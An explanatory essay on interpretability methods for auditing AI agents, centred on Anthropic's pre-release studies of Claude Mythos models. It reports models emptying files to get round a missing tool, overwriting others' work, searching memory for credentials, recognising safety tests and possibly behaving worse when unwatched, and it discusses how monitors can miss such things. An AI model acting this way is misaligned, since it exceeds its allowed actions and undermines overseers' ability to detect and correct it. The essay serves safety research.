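Suppose a customer-service agent refunds £900 instead of £90 after 40 steps, having written "refund due: £900" in its notes at step 13. Applied to the obvious token, "900" in the final tool call, Integrated Gradients would probably give that note the highest score, and patching might find heads that copy the number. Both results could be correct without explaining why the agent wrote the wrong amount in its notes.

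It makes more sense to look first for the step where the mistake became likely. The researcher cuts the transcript after a chosen step, lets the model continue 20 times with simulated tools, and counts the wrong refunds. If one continuation in 20 goes wrong after step 12 but 17 in 20 go wrong after step 13, step 13 is the one to explain. The target can then be the logit of "900" minus the logit of "90" in the note. Testing every step would take 800 continuations. Repeatedly halving the range would take about 120, but could miss the right step if the error rate rises and falls several times.

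Models sometimes don't write out the decisive step in their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When the decisive step is unwritten, the researcher has to choose a position inside the model as well as an output token. In one set of tests, Anthropic examined the end of the marker that opens the model's turn, where the model often stores information about its upcoming reply.

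### What Anthropic found before release

Anthropic scans long transcripts for suspicious features and examines the ones that stand out, a method described in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The team listed concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) and found sparse-autoencoder features that matched them. The autoencoder covered one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, according to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*.

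The team then sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged those whose strongest activation of a feature was in the top 1% of a reference set. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts and removed those where, for example, the model being trained was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying of those that remained.

In one case, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active while the model planned this. The workaround solved the task, but rewarding it might have taught the model to ignore implied restrictions. Anthropic says it sometimes corrected training problems that the monitoring had found, but never trained the model directly on the feature activations. Such training could teach a model to behave badly without activating the features.

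The team also intervened on features to investigate destructive actions, such as overwriting a colleague's work. They cut real transcripts just before the action and let an earlier version of the model continue from there while they strengthened or weakened chosen directions in its activations. Strengthening directions for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Strengthening directions for frustration or caution had the opposite effect.

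A feature's name was a poor guide to its effect. In one transcript, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Weakening this feature made the model attempt the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it, which might be expected to increase risky behaviour, also reduced the searching, because the model now refused the task as unsafe.

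Anthropic had less success explaining why some kinds of bad behaviour increased during later training. A feature's effect often changed during training, so a rise in its activation was hard to interpret. In some cases, a plain text search of the training data for key phrases found examples that had reinforced the behaviour.

Anthropic also examined whether the model treated safety tests as tests, using an activation verbaliser, a language model trained to describe an activation in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train a verbaliser together with a second model that reconstructs the activation from the description. A more accurate reconstruction requires a more informative description, but training does not directly reward the description for being faithful.

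In the safety tests of Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs that it recognised a test, usually without saying so, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In ordinary coding work inside Anthropic, about 0.3% of 2,700 turns showed such signs. These figures are uncertain because the verbaliser can invent details and a separate detector agreed with it only weakly.

When Anthropic suppressed the directions linked to test awareness in an earlier version of the model, it became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist misuse, with limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Anthropic had seen similar results in Claude Opus 4.6, and thezvi's commentary *Claude Opus 4.6* gives two possible explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or recognising a suspicious scenario may be part of how it spots misuse in any setting. Only the first explanation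 would mean that the tests overstated the model's safety.

The most specific change to come from this kind of work was a fix to a Claude model that sometimes answered in an unexpected language. AI Beat (2026) reports that a natural language autoencoder showed the model was inferring the user's language from slight cues. Anthropic traced this to malformed training data and corrected it.

Other findings are harder to act on. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that internal analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. This suggests that teaching the model to recognise such actions would not be enough to stop them. Anthropic did not report delaying or cancelling a release because of the internal evidence in any of these examples. Outsiders cannot repeat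 the tests on Claude because its weights are closed, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and trained autoencoders for several open models.

### Judging methods by a measurable task

None of these investigations explained the whole model. Supporters of pragmatic interpretability accept this and judge a method by how well it does on a measurable task. Barez and colleagues describe one such task, an audit in which researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and ask other teams to discover it. The teams use different tools, so the results show which tools help. On an automated audit of this type, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with natural language autoencoders did better than the tested alternatives and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

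The comparison has to include simple methods. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* says that attempts to use features for practical jobs, such as lie detection, generally failed to beat simpler techniques. Barez and colleagues say that prompting often controls a model's behaviour better than changing its activations does. By the pragmatic standard, the text search that found the source of some of Mythos Preview's bad behaviour was a success, although it revealed nothing about the model's internals.

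A tool can also be worth using even if it produces nothing more than good leads. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* takes this view of the Jacobian lens, a newer tool for reading activations that is easier to build than a sparse autoencoder. The reviewer expects the lens to raise many false alarms and miss many problems, but still thinks it could become a standard tool for auditors. An auditor can check a lead by reading the transcript or running an intervention, so a false alarm mainly wastes time.

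Missing a problem is more serious, and this risk is the main argument for what Barez and colleagues call ambitious interpretability, the attempt to explain completely how a model works. If researchers examine 30% of a model's computation and find no mechanism for deception, there may still be one in the other 70%. A tool that finds hidden goals that researchers planted may still miss one that arose during ordinary training. A monitor or steering direction that passes a test can also stop working on a new kind of input, and the software won't report an error.

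But a complete account is still far off. Most results of the ambitious approach come from small, controlled settings, and even there they have needed revision. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations from abstract algebra. One team published an explanation of the networks' algorithm in 2023, another argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed a different explanation, and a third showed in 2025 that both explanations were incomplete.

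Barez and colleagues think developers should generally be able to deploy a model that meets well-defined practical thresholds, with exceptions for high-stakes uses. This is reasonable if developers also limit what they claim. A pragmatic test can justify correcting a faulty training task or reading a flagged transcript, but not saying that a model contains no mechanism for deception. Barez and colleagues suggest reporting that researchers found no such mechanism among the components and connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, so that readers know how much of the model nobody has checked.
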